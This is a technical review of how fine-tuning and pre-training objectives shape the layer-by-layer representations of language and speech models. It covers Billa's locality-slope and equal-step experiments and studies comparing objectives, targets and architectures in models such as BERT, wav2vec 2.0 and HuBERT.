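Billa measured the pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models, from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to Pythia-6.9B. Besides transformers, the models included Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Every run used the same 475,000 Wikipedia sentences. Some runs continued the model's own pre-training objective. Others switched to recovering hidden spans of words, to SimCSE, or to Barlow Twins, which makes two vectors of the same input agree while keeping their dimensions uncorrelated. Some BERT runs used next-sentence prediction, the model's second pre-training objective.

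For each run, Billa took the Procrustes distance between the old and new representations of 290 inputs at seven depths, from 10% of the way up the network to the last layer. A straight line through the seven points,

change = α × depth + β

gives the locality slope α, which is positive if change tends to increase towards the output. When BERT-base continued with masked prediction, the distance was 0.066 at the lowest depth and 0.330 at the last layer, and the slope was 0.265.

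The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under ordinary training. The exception, at −0.03, was CodeGen, a model of program code, trained with the Barlow Twins objective and frozen normalisation weights. Replacing the probe inputs, which were mathematical and relational statements, with Wikipedia sentences did not change the order of BERT's objectives. All 12 runs on larger OPT and Pythia models also had positive slopes, although those above 1.4 billion parameters used LoRA.

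The near-unanimity overstates the case a little. One of the five "ordinary training" set-ups, with 38 of the 190 runs, froze the bottom half of the network, which almost guarantees a positive slope. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Pythia-160m was trained with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at the lowest depth, about 1.2 through the middle of the network and only 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.418 because the first point was so low.

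### Giving every layer the same step size

To test the gradient-size explanation, Billa added a control called equal-step. After each ordinary AdamW step, the procedure compares every layer's new weights with a copy of the old ones. Let W be a layer's old weights and ΔW the change that AdamW has just made. The procedure replaces that change with

0.001 × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

so that every layer moves by exactly 0.1% of the size of its own weights. Suppose two layers both have weights of norm 50, and AdamW moves the upper one by 0.10 and the lower one by 0.01. Equal-step halves the first update and multiplies the second by five, so both become 0.05. The direction of each layer's update stays as AdamW chose it. If larger updates near the output were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

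Billa ran this control on five small models with four objectives each. Four of the 20 results show how much the outcome varied:

| Model and new objective | Slope, standard | Slope, equal-step | Equal-step change at 10%, 60% and 100% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked prediction | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.51 |
| OPT-125m, hidden spans | 0.187 | 0.385 | 0.14, 0.26, 0.47 |
| Pythia-160m, next-word prediction | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.37, 0.88, 0.48 |
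| GPT-2 medium, SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 | 1.07, 1.01, 1.13 |

BERT kept 90% of its slope, and OPT's slope doubled. At face value, update size explains almost none of the slope in these two models and all of it in the other two.

The last column suggests that both conclusions are too simple, because a slope of zero can describe two different patterns. Pythia changed most in the middle of the network and less at both ends. GPT-2 changed by about 1.0 at every depth, on a scale with a maximum of 1.41, so its representations became almost unrecognisable.

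The slope can survive even when change becomes less concentrated in the top layers, because it grows whenever every layer changes more. The equal-step runs moved the models much further than standard training did, even though Billa had chosen the 0.1% to keep the total similar. In OPT's standard run, the last layer changed 23 times as much as the lowest depth measured. In the equal-step run, it changed only about three times as much, and its share of the change across the seven depths fell from 74% to 25%. In BERT, the ratio between top and bottom fell from 5 to 1.8. The top layers stood out far less once every layer took equal steps, so update size seems to account for a good part of the concentration, even where the slope survived.

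The two conditions in each row differ in more than the rescaling, though Billa writes that it is the only difference. The standard runs lowered the learning rate by 5% with each layer down from the top, which the equal-step runs did not. BERT also trained for three passes through the data in the standard runs and one in the equal-step runs. The learning rates matter little here. In further runs with one rate for all layers, the same calculation gives slopes of 0.257 for BERT and 0.201 for OPT, close to the values in the table.

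### Sequential and parallel blocks

Billa's explanation for the different outcomes starts with the design of the blocks. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the feedforward part of a layer works on the residual stream after attention has added to it. Pythia and CodeGen instead run the two parts side by side on the same input:

new h = h + attention(h) + feedforward(h)

In the sequential models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 equal-step runs. For the parallel models, Billa counts a positive slope in 2 of 8 runs, both in CodeGen. This count leaves out a slope of +0.018 for Pythia on hidden spans, which Billa includes in another count. Billa suggests that a sequential block builds up differences between depths because each computation depends on the one before it. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP write to the residual stream independently, so less of this difference would remain once the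 updates are equal. Billa presents this explanation as consistent with the data, not as a demonstrated mechanism.

The results for larger models undermine it. Billa repeated the control with next-word prediction on OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, with the same number of steps and effective batch size as in the small runs.

| Model | Blocks | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
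| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The difference between the block types reverses with scale, though Billa describes it as narrowing. At the larger scale, the parallel model has the larger slope, by 0.166, and equalising the updates makes its profile steeper. If parallel blocks prevented depth structure from forming, the larger parallel model should not have it.

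Two models per family, with one run each, cannot establish a trend in either direction. No two of the five models in the original comparison differ only in block type. OPT and Pythia had different training data and tokenisers, and CodeGen's training data included large amounts of program code. Billa acknowledges that a causal claim would need models that differ only in block type. So far, the results show that the two groups of models behaved differently at one size, but not that block type was the cause.

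### Why contrastive objectives collapse in causal models

The type of objective separates the results at least as well as block type does. Four of the five models are causal, so their attention excludes later tokens. These models kept a positive slope in 7 of 8 equal-step runs when trained to predict the next word or hidden spans, but in only 2 of 8 when trained with SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which Billa groups as contrastive. With SimCSE, the slope vanished or turned negative in all four causal models but rose in BERT.

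According to Billa, a contrastive loss in a causal model sends almost no gradient to the lowest layers, so standard training barely changes them. Equal-step still requires them to move by 0.1% per step, which magnifies what is mostly noise. The figures for OPT fit this explanation well. With SimCSE, the change at the lowest depth was 0.009 under standard training and 1.19 under equal-step, which is more than the last layer changed.

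Weak gradients alone should not make the lower layers change less, because AdamW largely compensates for gradient size. The gradients there would also have to be inconsistent from batch to batch, or so small that ε dominates the denominator of AdamW's update. The reason also can't simply be that the loss depends on few tokens. In causal models it depends only on the last token of a sentence, but SimCSE's gradient was also sparse in BERT, where 1.6% of its entries at the last layer were non-zero, compared with 6.6% for masked prediction.

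The models may also have finished learning early. In separate experiments by Billa, the SimCSE loss had fallen to about 0.001 in BERT and 0.005 in Mamba after 2,000 steps, while a full equal-step run at the usual batch size lasts about 15,000. If the causal transformers learn SimCSE as quickly, they have almost nothing left to learn for most of the run, and the extra steps would scramble the representations at every depth. Stopping the control when the loss levels off would test this.

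On either account, the collapse is weak evidence about where SimCSE would change a causal model if all layers received equally useful updates, because the layers had to move without a clear direction. BERT's result for SimCSE also needs caution, because much of its slope of 0.668 comes from the lowest depth. The equal-step distance was 0.51 there, had already reached 1.02 a quarter of the way up, and ended at 1.24.

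### What a surviving slope can show

Billa takes a slope that remains under equal-step as a sign of depth structure intrinsic to the model. But change could also grow with depth even if no layer is special, because each layer's output includes the changes made in earlier layers. The output of layer 10 contains the changes made in layers 1 to 10, while the output of layer 2 contains those of only two layers.

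Suppose the residual stream starts with length 5, and each of 12 layers adds a component of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. Fine-tuning then shifts each of these components by 0.1, again at right angles. After the first layer, the total shift is 0.1/√26, or 2.0% of the stream's length. After the twelfth, it is 0.1 × √12/√37, or 5.7%. The relative shift nearly triples from the first layer to the twelfth, although fine-tuning changed every layer's component by the same amount.

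Changes can also compound. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) replaced the attention in an image transformer with a more efficient approximation. The errors of the individual layers added up to 0.35, but with all layers replaced at once, the error at the final output was 2.28. The two figures come from different outputs, so their ratio is only a rough guide. But *AG-REPA* (2026) points out that later layers may amplify, preserve or dampen a change, depending on their weights.

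Layers that take equal-sized steps can still move different distances. If each step is 0.1% of the size of a layer's original weights, 15,625 steps in the same direction move the layer a distance more than 15 times that size, while independent steps move it only about 12.5% of that size. Steps can cancel even more in real training. In the one layer that *Representational drift in a code model* measured, 1,000 steps of pre-training moved the weights only 51% to 67% as far as independent steps would have. If gradients are more consistent near the output, the top layers still move furthest when every layer takes equal-sized steps.

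Billa's experiments do not test what happens when every layer receives random updates of the same size, which would be a useful comparison. If random updates produced an equally steep slope, the slope would come from the way changes pass through the network and not from anything the new objective required. The flat and negative slopes show that accumulation does not always produce a rising profile, although in the contrastive runs the distances may be too close to their maximum to rise any further.

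### How the new objective affects steepness

Billa also asked whether the slope depends on how different the new objective is from the old one. To measure the difference without training, Billa ran the same batches of text through the pre-trained model and recorded the gradient of each objective's loss at the last layer's output. The objective distance is the Procrustes distance between the two sets of gradients, which is zero for the model's own pre-training objective.

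Within eight of the nine smaller models, more distant objectives tended to have steeper slopes. If the two were unrelated, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of

2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.039

With a simpler distance, based on the angle between the average gradients, the correlation was positive in all nine models (p ≈ 0.004). This p-value overstates the evidence somewhat because it is calculated as if the models were independent, and BERT-base and BERT-large are two sizes of the same model. Each correlation also uses only four or five objectives, one of which is always the pre-training objective. But the relation does not depend on including that objective, since the rank correlation pooled over all models was 0.68 with the pre-training objectives and 0.71 without them.

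Switching from masked prediction to SimCSE roughly doubles both BERT-base's slope, from 0.265 to 0.546, and its average change over the seven depths, from 0.17 to 0.33. The steeper slope therefore mostly reflects more change overall, distributed across the depths in much the same proportions.

How much the layers near the output change depends on more than the distance between the new task and the pre-training objective. BERT's steepest slope, 1.09 on average, came from next-sentence prediction, even though BERT had learned that task in pre-training. On Billa's data, the old head predicted that the second sentence followed the first in 88% of cases, when the correct share was half. Training had to correct a confident and consistent error, which strongly changed the layers near the output. Mamba changed barely more on hidden spans than on its own objective, although one measure put the two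 far apart. It barely learned the hidden-span task, so the large mismatch had little effect.

The slope was also positive in every run with a distance of zero, where training continued on the original objective, with averages from 0.12 in Pythia to 0.47 in GPT-2. If the top layers changed most only because they were specialised for an old objective, further training on that objective should not change them more than the other layers. Some of the change may be adaptation to Wikipedia text, but a large change near the output is not enough to show that a layer had been specialised for a different task.

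### How the width varies between models

Models also differ in how widely the change is spread across layers. In the paper's CKA results, averaged over all objectives and ordinary training set-ups, the last layer accounts for 41% of the total change over the seven depths in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2. Change here is defined as 1 − CKA, and an even spread would give each depth 14%.

The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) showed that when one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in each of two sets of activations, CKA compares only those two directions. This seems to hide changes in OPT's other directions. In the equal-step runs, a Procrustes distance of about 0.4 corresponded to a CKA change of 0.134 in one layer of BERT and 0.004 in one layer of OPT.

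The last layer's share can be calculated from Billa's depth tables with either measure. The two right-hand columns show the results for one standard run per model, on its pre-training objective.

| Model | CKA, average of all runs | CKA, one run | Procrustes, same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 41% | 44% | 27% |
| Pythia-160m | 47% | 59% | 28% |
| CodeGen-350M | 56% | 62% | 25% |
| Mamba-130m | 69% | 78% | 42% |
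| GPT-2 medium | 98% | 99% | 62% |
| OPT-125m | 100% | 100% | 56% |

GPT-2 and OPT are still the most concentrated by Procrustes distance, but about 40% of their change lies below the last layer. They therefore do differ from the parallel models, Pythia and CodeGen, but by less than it first appears. All four models were trained to predict the next word, so this objective alone does not determine how widely the change spreads across layers. Billa attributes the difference to architecture, which is plausible, but the models also had different training data. The figures for Pythia and CodeGen are also averages over fine-tuning objectives that gave very different results, with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points.

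### Evidence from other models and tasks

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Billa or repeated the equal-step control. Related work extends the basic observation to kinds of training that Billa left out, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained a 28-layer language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The shift in its representations (one minus the cosine similarity) rose from 0.013 at layer 1 to 0.511 at layer 28. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning changed the upper third of Gemma 2 models most. In the largest model, however, the upper third changed less than the lower third when the last two layers were excluded.

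None of these studies equalised the updates, but others suggest that the training settings shape the profile. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that attention in the late layers narrowed sharply mainly when full fine-tuning used a high learning rate. The data also matter. *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model for tables on synthetic data from several generators. With data from one generator, the change in the weights grew strongly towards the output, while with data from another it was fairly even across the layers. Billa used only one corpus, Wikipedia, and so could not have detected such a difference.

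The layers that change most are not necessarily the most important for the new task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four language models on sentiment, question answering and translation. The largest changes, measured by CKA, were in roughly the last tenth of each network. The researchers then estimated how much the answers depended on each connection between components, and confirmed the estimates by replacing the activations passing through the 400 highest-ranked connections with those from a corrupted input. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most.

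Restricting training to part of a network gives a similar result. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters on only the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On learning the meanings of invented words, training the early layers scored 21 percentage points higher than training the late ones and came close to training every layer (97.2% against 99.7%), although the model was then much worse at using the words in new ways. For new facts, training the late layers worked best of the three.

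Billa tried using the measured change in each layer to decide where to put adapters. In Mamba, where the change is concentrated near the output, adapters on the layers that had changed most did better than adapters on random layers in five of six comparisons. In BERT, they did worse than adapters on random layers at masked prediction, with a loss of 2.44 against 2.31. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all the layers gave a lower loss of 2.26.

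## The argument that the training objective sets the layer profile

How far a layer moves in fine-tuning does not reveal what made it different from its neighbours in the first place. To find that out, researchers compare networks that differ in their training or their design. Several of them have concluded that the pre-training objective sets the layer profile and that architecture matters much less. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

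1. Untrained networks do not have the profile.
2. Networks with the same architecture and different objectives have different profiles.
3. Networks with the same objective and different architectures have similar profiles.
4. Fine-tuning changes the profile of a network whose architecture stays the same.

Each premise has some evidence, but the premise that architecture matters less has the least. "Objective" covers both the loss and the prediction targets, and in speech models the targets seem to matter more than the loss.

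### Untrained networks

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared eleven speech models and added a control with the same basic design but random weights. They used CCA to measure how closely each transformer layer's output resembled the features entering the transformer. In the trained models this similarity fell with depth, and in some of them it rose again near the top. In the random network it barely changed from one layer to the next. They took this as evidence that the profiles come from pre-training, not the architecture.

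The control was worth running because an architecture can produce a pattern without training. Even with random weights, the convolutional layers below the transformer differed in how closely they resembled a spectrogram, presumably because convolution works much like the filtering that produces one.

In the transformer, though, one would expect a nearly flat profile before training. Layers with small random weights add little to the residual stream, so the output of layer 12 is still largely the original input. The untrained control therefore shows that the architecture does not produce the trained network's profile on its own, but not whether the architecture influences what training produces, for example by making some solutions easier for gradient descent to reach.

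The gap between an untrained and a trained network also depends on the kind of information. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed them throughout pre-training. After only 100 updates, the best layer had an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68 for finding the boundaries between phones, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 at the end. The score for identifying the phoneme was only about 0.18 then, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 at the end. Most of the boundary information that a probe can read is therefore available almost from the start, but the network has to learn to make phonemes readable.

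The training data also affects what the layers hold, even when the objective and architecture stay the same. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and compared them with a wav2vec 2.0 model that another team had trained on 900 hours of everyday sounds other than speech. That model had the same architecture and objective as two of the six, but the models trained on Dutch generally did better on all nine kinds of structure tested, from acoustic detail to syntax.

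### Three objectives in the same text model

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) is the best-controlled comparison of objectives in text. It compares six-layer transformers trained on next-word prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same sentences and the same initial weights. For translation, it examines only the encoder, which reads the source sentence.

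They then measured how much each token's vector revealed about the token itself. They collected 5 million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent word pieces, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between the cluster and the word piece.

| Objective | Use of the top layer's vector | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
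| Next-word prediction | Predicts the next token | Falls |
| Masked prediction | Predicts the token at the same position | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | Goes to a decoder, which writes the translation | Falls much less |

The recovery under masked prediction looks like the autoencoder-style profile of wav2vec 2.0. But in most cases the input token is also the correct answer, so the top layers could be returning to either. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues examined positions where they had replaced the input with a random token. In "the cat chair on the mat", where "chair" has replaced "sat", a return to the input would bring back "chair". They found that information about the input token fell with depth while information about the correct token rose, so the top layers were moving towards the prediction target.

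Syntactic information changed in a similar way across the layers. Voita and colleagues tracked it using labels that describe how a word combines with the words on either side of it. In the masked model, these labels became less important to the representation in the higher layers. The next-word model first built up information about the part of the label concerning the words on the left, then lost it as it formed information about the words to come.

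The CCA distance between models with different objectives was much greater than between models with the same objective but different random starting weights. The findings held for two language pairs and for datasets from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs.

The models' architectures were not quite identical, though. The next-word model could attend only to earlier tokens, which might partly explain its profile. The masked model and the translation encoder both used the whole sentence, so comparing those two is fairer, and their profiles still differed. But the translation encoder passes its vectors to a decoder and does not predict words itself. The masked model also trained for a fixed million steps, while the others trained until they converged. The comparison shows that the training task as a whole can change the profile of a given stack of layers, but it does not isolate the effect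 of the loss.

### What speech models have to predict

The range of objectives is wider in speech. Wav2vec 2.0 has to pick out a coded version of the features that enter its transformer. HuBERT instead predicts labels made before training by sorting audio frames into clusters. In the first of its two training stages, the labels come from clusters of MFCCs, a standard compact description of a sound's spectrum. In the second, a new network starts from random weights and learns to predict clusters of the first network's layer 6 outputs. The HuBERT that most people use comes from the second stage.

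The table combines results from Pasad, Shi and Livescu with those in Pasad's later thesis. XLSR-53 is a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53 languages. WavLM is related to HuBERT but also learns from speech with added noise. VG-HuBERT learns to match speech with images.

| Models | What they learn to predict or match | Similarity to the input near the top | Phone and word information |
|---|---|---|---|
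| wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53 | Features entering the transformer | Rises clearly | Peaks in the middle, drops at the top |
| HuBERT, WavLM | Clusters from an intermediate layer | Rises a little | Concentrated in higher layers |
| Whisper | Written transcripts | Keeps falling | Word information rises up to the last layer |
| VG-HuBERT | Images | Keeps falling | Phone information drops sharply at the top |

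Models with similar objectives had similar profiles even when they differed in size or in the language of their training data. This supports the second premise, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Whisper, for instance, differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its data, input features and use of a decoder, as well as in its objective.

VG-HuBERT allows a closer comparison because it started from HuBERT's trained weights. Training with images then sharply reduced the phone information in its last layers. Pasad suggests that matching speech with images may not require this information. However, the recordings changed along with the objective, so the images may not have caused the whole reduction.

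Two other models that learn from images seem to offer a test within a single network. FaST-VGS learns only to match speech with images, and its layers become steadily less similar to the input. FaST-VGS+ also learns this matching, but its last four layers are trained with an additional contrastive loss like that of wav2vec 2.0, and the network's output becomes more similar to the input again at the top. Pasad attributes the difference to this extra loss.

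The explanation is plausible, but the models' initial weights complicate it. Both started from wav2vec 2.0's weights, but FaST-VGS took only eight of the 12 layers, while FaST-VGS+ took all 12. If the extra four were the top four, they already resembled the input before any training on images, and the contrastive loss may have preserved their profile in FaST-VGS+ without creating it. Pasad, Shi and Livescu had also found that phone and word information in FaST-VGS peaked in intermediate layers and fell at the top, as in wav2vec 2.0. They called the reason unclear, since FaST-VGS has no loss that would pull it back towards the input.

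### Different architectures with the same objective

Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020) are the usual source for the claim that architecture matters less than the training objective. In *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, they trained nine small speech models on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. One was a convolutional network, and the others were transformers or GRUs, which read the audio one frame at a time and carry a running state forward.

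| Objective | Models |
|---|---|
| Predict a later frame | GRU and transformer, each in a one-directional and a two-directional version |
| Reconstruct hidden frames | GRU and transformer, both two-directional |
| Pick out a later frame from distractors | GRU with distractors from several speakers; GRU and convolutional network with distractors from the same recording |

They used linear CKA and a variant of CCA to compare the models' outputs on two sets of recordings. Two models with the same objective were always more similar than two models with different objectives. For example, the GRU that predicted later frames was more similar to the transformer trained on the same task than to the GRU that picked later frames out from distractors, even though both GRUs read in one direction. When the objective was the same, direction affected similarity more than the choice between GRU and transformer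 did.

The design has two gaps. All the models that reconstruct masked frames read in both directions, and no transformer was trained with distractors. But the comparison between the two one-directional GRUs avoids both problems and agrees with the general result.

A more serious limitation for this argument is that Chung and colleagues compared only the models' output representations and, as Pasad, Shi and Livescu pointed out, did not measure layer profiles. Two networks can produce similar outputs even if phone information peaks at different depths. The objective should also have the most influence on the output, because it is closest to the loss. And the GRUs and transformers had only three layers, too few to show much of a profile.

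Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, kept HuBERT's training procedure but replaced its transformer blocks with Mamba blocks, in both one-directional and two-directional versions. They measured each layer's CCA similarity to phone labels. In every model the similarity rose with depth and peaked at or near the last layer, so replacing the transformer blocks did not change where the peak occurred.

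The rest of the profile changed more with the architecture. The Mamba models' similarity to phones started lower in the early layers and rose more steeply to about the same peak. Their representations were also generally more similar to speaker identity, and their similarity to an emotion model's representations kept rising up to the last layers, where the transformers' declined. These results suggest that the objective strongly influenced where phone information peaked, while the architecture affected how similarity rose to that peak and how the models represented other information. Each model was trained only once, and all of them used smaller batches than the original HuBERT.

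### What fine-tuning can prove

Fine-tuning can move the best layer to the top without changing the transformer's design, so the architecture alone does not determine the layer profile. The architecture may still have an effect, but an experiment that holds it constant cannot measure that effect. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for the layer where word information peaks in two imaginary 12-layer networks.

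| Invented peak layers | Contrastive pre-training | Fine-tuning for transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 6 | 12 |
| Architecture B | 5 | 7 |

Changing the objective moves the peak by six layers in architecture A but only two in architecture B, so a researcher who studies only A may wrongly conclude that the objective alone sets the profile. The main effect of the objective is the average of these shifts, (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 layers. The main effect of the architecture is nearly as large. It is the average difference between the two architectures under the same objective, (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 layers. The effect of each factor also depends on the other, which is called an interaction, so neither factor sets the profile by itself.

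If the second row had been 6 and 12, the architecture would have had no effect. The first row would be the same either way, and a study that fine-tunes one model provides only that row. That row also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the data, labels and head change too.

Determining whether the objective or the architecture sets the layer profile requires profiles for every combination of the two. Voita and colleagues in effect varied the objective within one architecture, and Lin and colleagues varied the architecture under one objective. In *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of three objectives and two architectures, but they measured task performance, not layer profiles. The third objective, TERA, reconstructs hidden or altered audio. The Small architecture had three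 wide layers, and the Slim architecture had 12 narrow ones. All six models had about 20 million parameters and the same computing budget. After pre-training, the researchers froze the models and trained a separate module for each task.

| Objective | Phone error rate: Small → Slim | Speaker identification accuracy: Small → Slim |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 36.3% → 21.9% | 59.1% → 59.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 37.4% → 27.7% | 43.8% → 40.5% |
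| TERA | 37.0% → 30.5% | 53.2% → 55.1% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the architecture had more impact than the objective, the reverse of what Chung and colleagues had found. The phone results support Liu and colleagues' conclusion, since switching from Small to Slim lowered the error rate by an average of 10 points, while the best and worst objectives differed by less than 5 when averaged over the two architectures. But the objective had more impact on speaker accuracy, which differed by 17 points between objectives and, on average, by less than half a point between architectures.

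In the phone results, the effect of the objective also depended on model depth. The choice of objective changed the error rate by only about 1 point in the three-layer models, but by almost 9 points in the 12-layer ones. If only shallow networks had been tested, the objective would have seemed to hardly matter for phones.

The two studies disagree partly about what counts as a change of architecture. Going from three layers to 12 changes a layer profile more than replacing a GRU with a transformer of the same depth. Whether the objective or the architecture matters more depends on which objectives and architectures one compares and on what one measures. The third premise is therefore reasonable for the location of the phone peak in HuBERT-like models, but it does not hold in general.

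### The loss or the targets

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have almost the same architecture but different layer profiles, so they have been a leading example of the training objective's influence. Huo and Dunbar (2025) asked which difference between the models explains their different profiles in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*.

HuBERT's loss has the same form as the contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0, but it compares the network's output with every label instead of only the correct one and 100 distractors from the same recording. HuBERT's target cluster labels stay fixed within each training stage, while wav2vec 2.0 learns its target codes during training.

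Huo and Dunbar built a version of HuBERT with the contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0 and trained both it and HuBERT in two stages. Both models learned to predict the same 100 clusters of acoustic features in the first stage, and the same 500 clusters from layer 6 of the first-stage HuBERT in the second. This two-by-two experiment varied the loss and the training stage. Every model trained for 250,000 updates on 960 hours of audiobooks.

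The stage affected the layer profile much more than the loss did. In both first-stage models, the CCA score for word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell to roughly its initial level by the top layer. In both second-stage models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Phone information dropped steeply above layer 9 in the first-stage models but not in the second-stage ones. Speaker information peaked in the last layers of the first-stage models but dropped there in the second-stage ones.

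The extra training that a second-stage model receives does not seem to explain its different profile. Huo and Dunbar trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, as many as both stages combined, and its profile still resembled those of the first-stage models. They also trained a third-stage HuBERT on clusters from layer 9 of the second-stage model. Word information rose again, phone information stayed about the same, and speaker information in the last layers fell further. The second and third stages both used 500 clusters, so a larger number of clusters cannot explain these changes.

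Huo and Dunbar use "training objective" in their title to mean only the loss. If the objective also includes the prediction targets, as in the four premises above, their experiment supports the claim that the objective shapes the layer profile. It is evidence against the narrower claim that the contrastive loss gives wav2vec 2.0 its distinctive top layers. Pasad, Shi and Livescu had already suspected that the layer supplying the targets might matter more than the form of the loss.

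However, the change of loss may have been fairly mild. The first stage had only 100 labels and each prediction had 100 distractors, so the two sets of candidates probably overlapped a good deal. Huo and Dunbar also limit their conclusion to masked prediction in models like these, and to phones, words and speakers.

### Why better targets would change the top layers

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers build abstractions and the last layers convert them into what the training targets require. Clusters of acoustic features do not correspond closely to phones or words. To predict them, the top layers have to restore acoustic detail, losing linguistic information present in the layers below. Clusters from layer 6 have already lost some of that detail, so the next network, which is trained to predict them, needs to restore less of it.

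If the training objective sets the layer profile, the last layers should keep the kinds of information that are prominent in the targets and lose the rest. The Dutch models allow a test of this. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-stage HuBERTs and two second-stage HuBERTs, each pair with different random seeds, and compared all six after 100,000 updates. The first-stage HuBERTs resembled wav2vec 2.0, with information about words and syntax mostly concentrated in layer 7 and a drop in the final layers. The last layers of the second-stage HuBERTs kept information about phones, syllables and the forms of words, but information about meaning and syntax peaked in lower layers and then declined.

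The second-stage model's targets came from layer 6 of the first-stage model. That layer encoded phones and syllables best, but it encoded parts of speech and syntax no better than the model trained on non-speech sounds. The top of the second-stage network thus kept roughly the information in its targets. The network's peak scores still exceeded those of the first-stage model on every linguistic measure, so it had learned more than the targets directly provided.

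Tanibata and colleagues also compared HuBERT's two stages, this time in English. Both stages used the same loss and architecture and ran for 250,000 updates, but phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. A linear probe gave the same two layers. The researchers attribute the shift to the second stage's new targets.

This result agrees with the others, but the two layer numbers alone are weak evidence because there was only one run per model and the best first-stage layer scored less than 0.002 above the next best. Tanibata and colleagues therefore rely on groups of layers, which show a much clearer difference. Between the ends of the two stages, the average F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. The second stage ended after 400,000 updates, so the amount of training was no longer equal. But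 the extra training is less likely to be the cause, because wav2vec 2.0's best layer settled at 7 or 8 after about 20,000 updates and stayed there until training ended at 650,000.

The absolute pitch of the voice remained easiest to read at layer 1 at every checkpoint of both models. New training targets can apparently rearrange the upper layers while leaving some of the acoustic information at the bottom.

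### Higher targets, higher peaks

If the depth of the target layer affects the profile, drawing targets from higher layers should push the peak upwards. Vielzeuf tested this with HuBERT, after observing that its first stage had an autoencoder-style profile like that of wav2vec 2.0 and its second stage had a weaker one. The new procedure split the same total number of updates into ten stages instead of two, each longer than the last, with targets from progressively higher layers. The best layer moved from the 9th to the 11th.

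Several things changed at once, so the higher targets may not be the only cause. The new procedure also had more stages, a different schedule and a constant 100 clusters. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, a version with ten stages of equal length had a word error rate of 5.5% on clean recordings, compared with 4.4% for Vielzeuf's reproduction of the original HuBERT and 4.1% for the version with progressively longer stages. This suggests that repeating the process more often is not enough. The 4.1% result falls within the reported interval for the reproduction, 4.05% to 4.77%, so it does not show a real improvement.

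Another version, which also increased the number of clusters from stage to stage, reached the reproduction's final error rate after 847 GPU hours instead of 1,900. A model with a higher peak is not necessarily better after fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning can rebuild the top layers.

The model data2vec is trained to predict a target that combines the outputs of several top layers in a slowly changing copy of itself. In Pasad's measurements, its phone and word information peaked twice, once at the lowest layer that supplies the target and once near the highest. The targets probably contributed to this pattern, although with only one model it could still be a coincidence.

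The text results also fit an explanation based on targets. Next-word prediction and masked prediction normally use the same kind of loss, which scores the probability the model gives the correct token. They differ in which token is correct and which other tokens the model can use. Information about the current token returns in the top layers when that token is the target, and fades when the target is the next token.

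### Where the loss and the architecture still come in

In other settings, the form of the loss can affect what a model represents. Chung and colleagues trained two GRUs to pick out the same kind of later frame from a set of distractors. The first model's distractors came from various speakers, while the second's came from the same recording as the target frame. A linear classifier trained on the first model's output misidentified the speaker 8.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the second. When all the candidates have the same voice, representing that voice does little to help the model choose between them.

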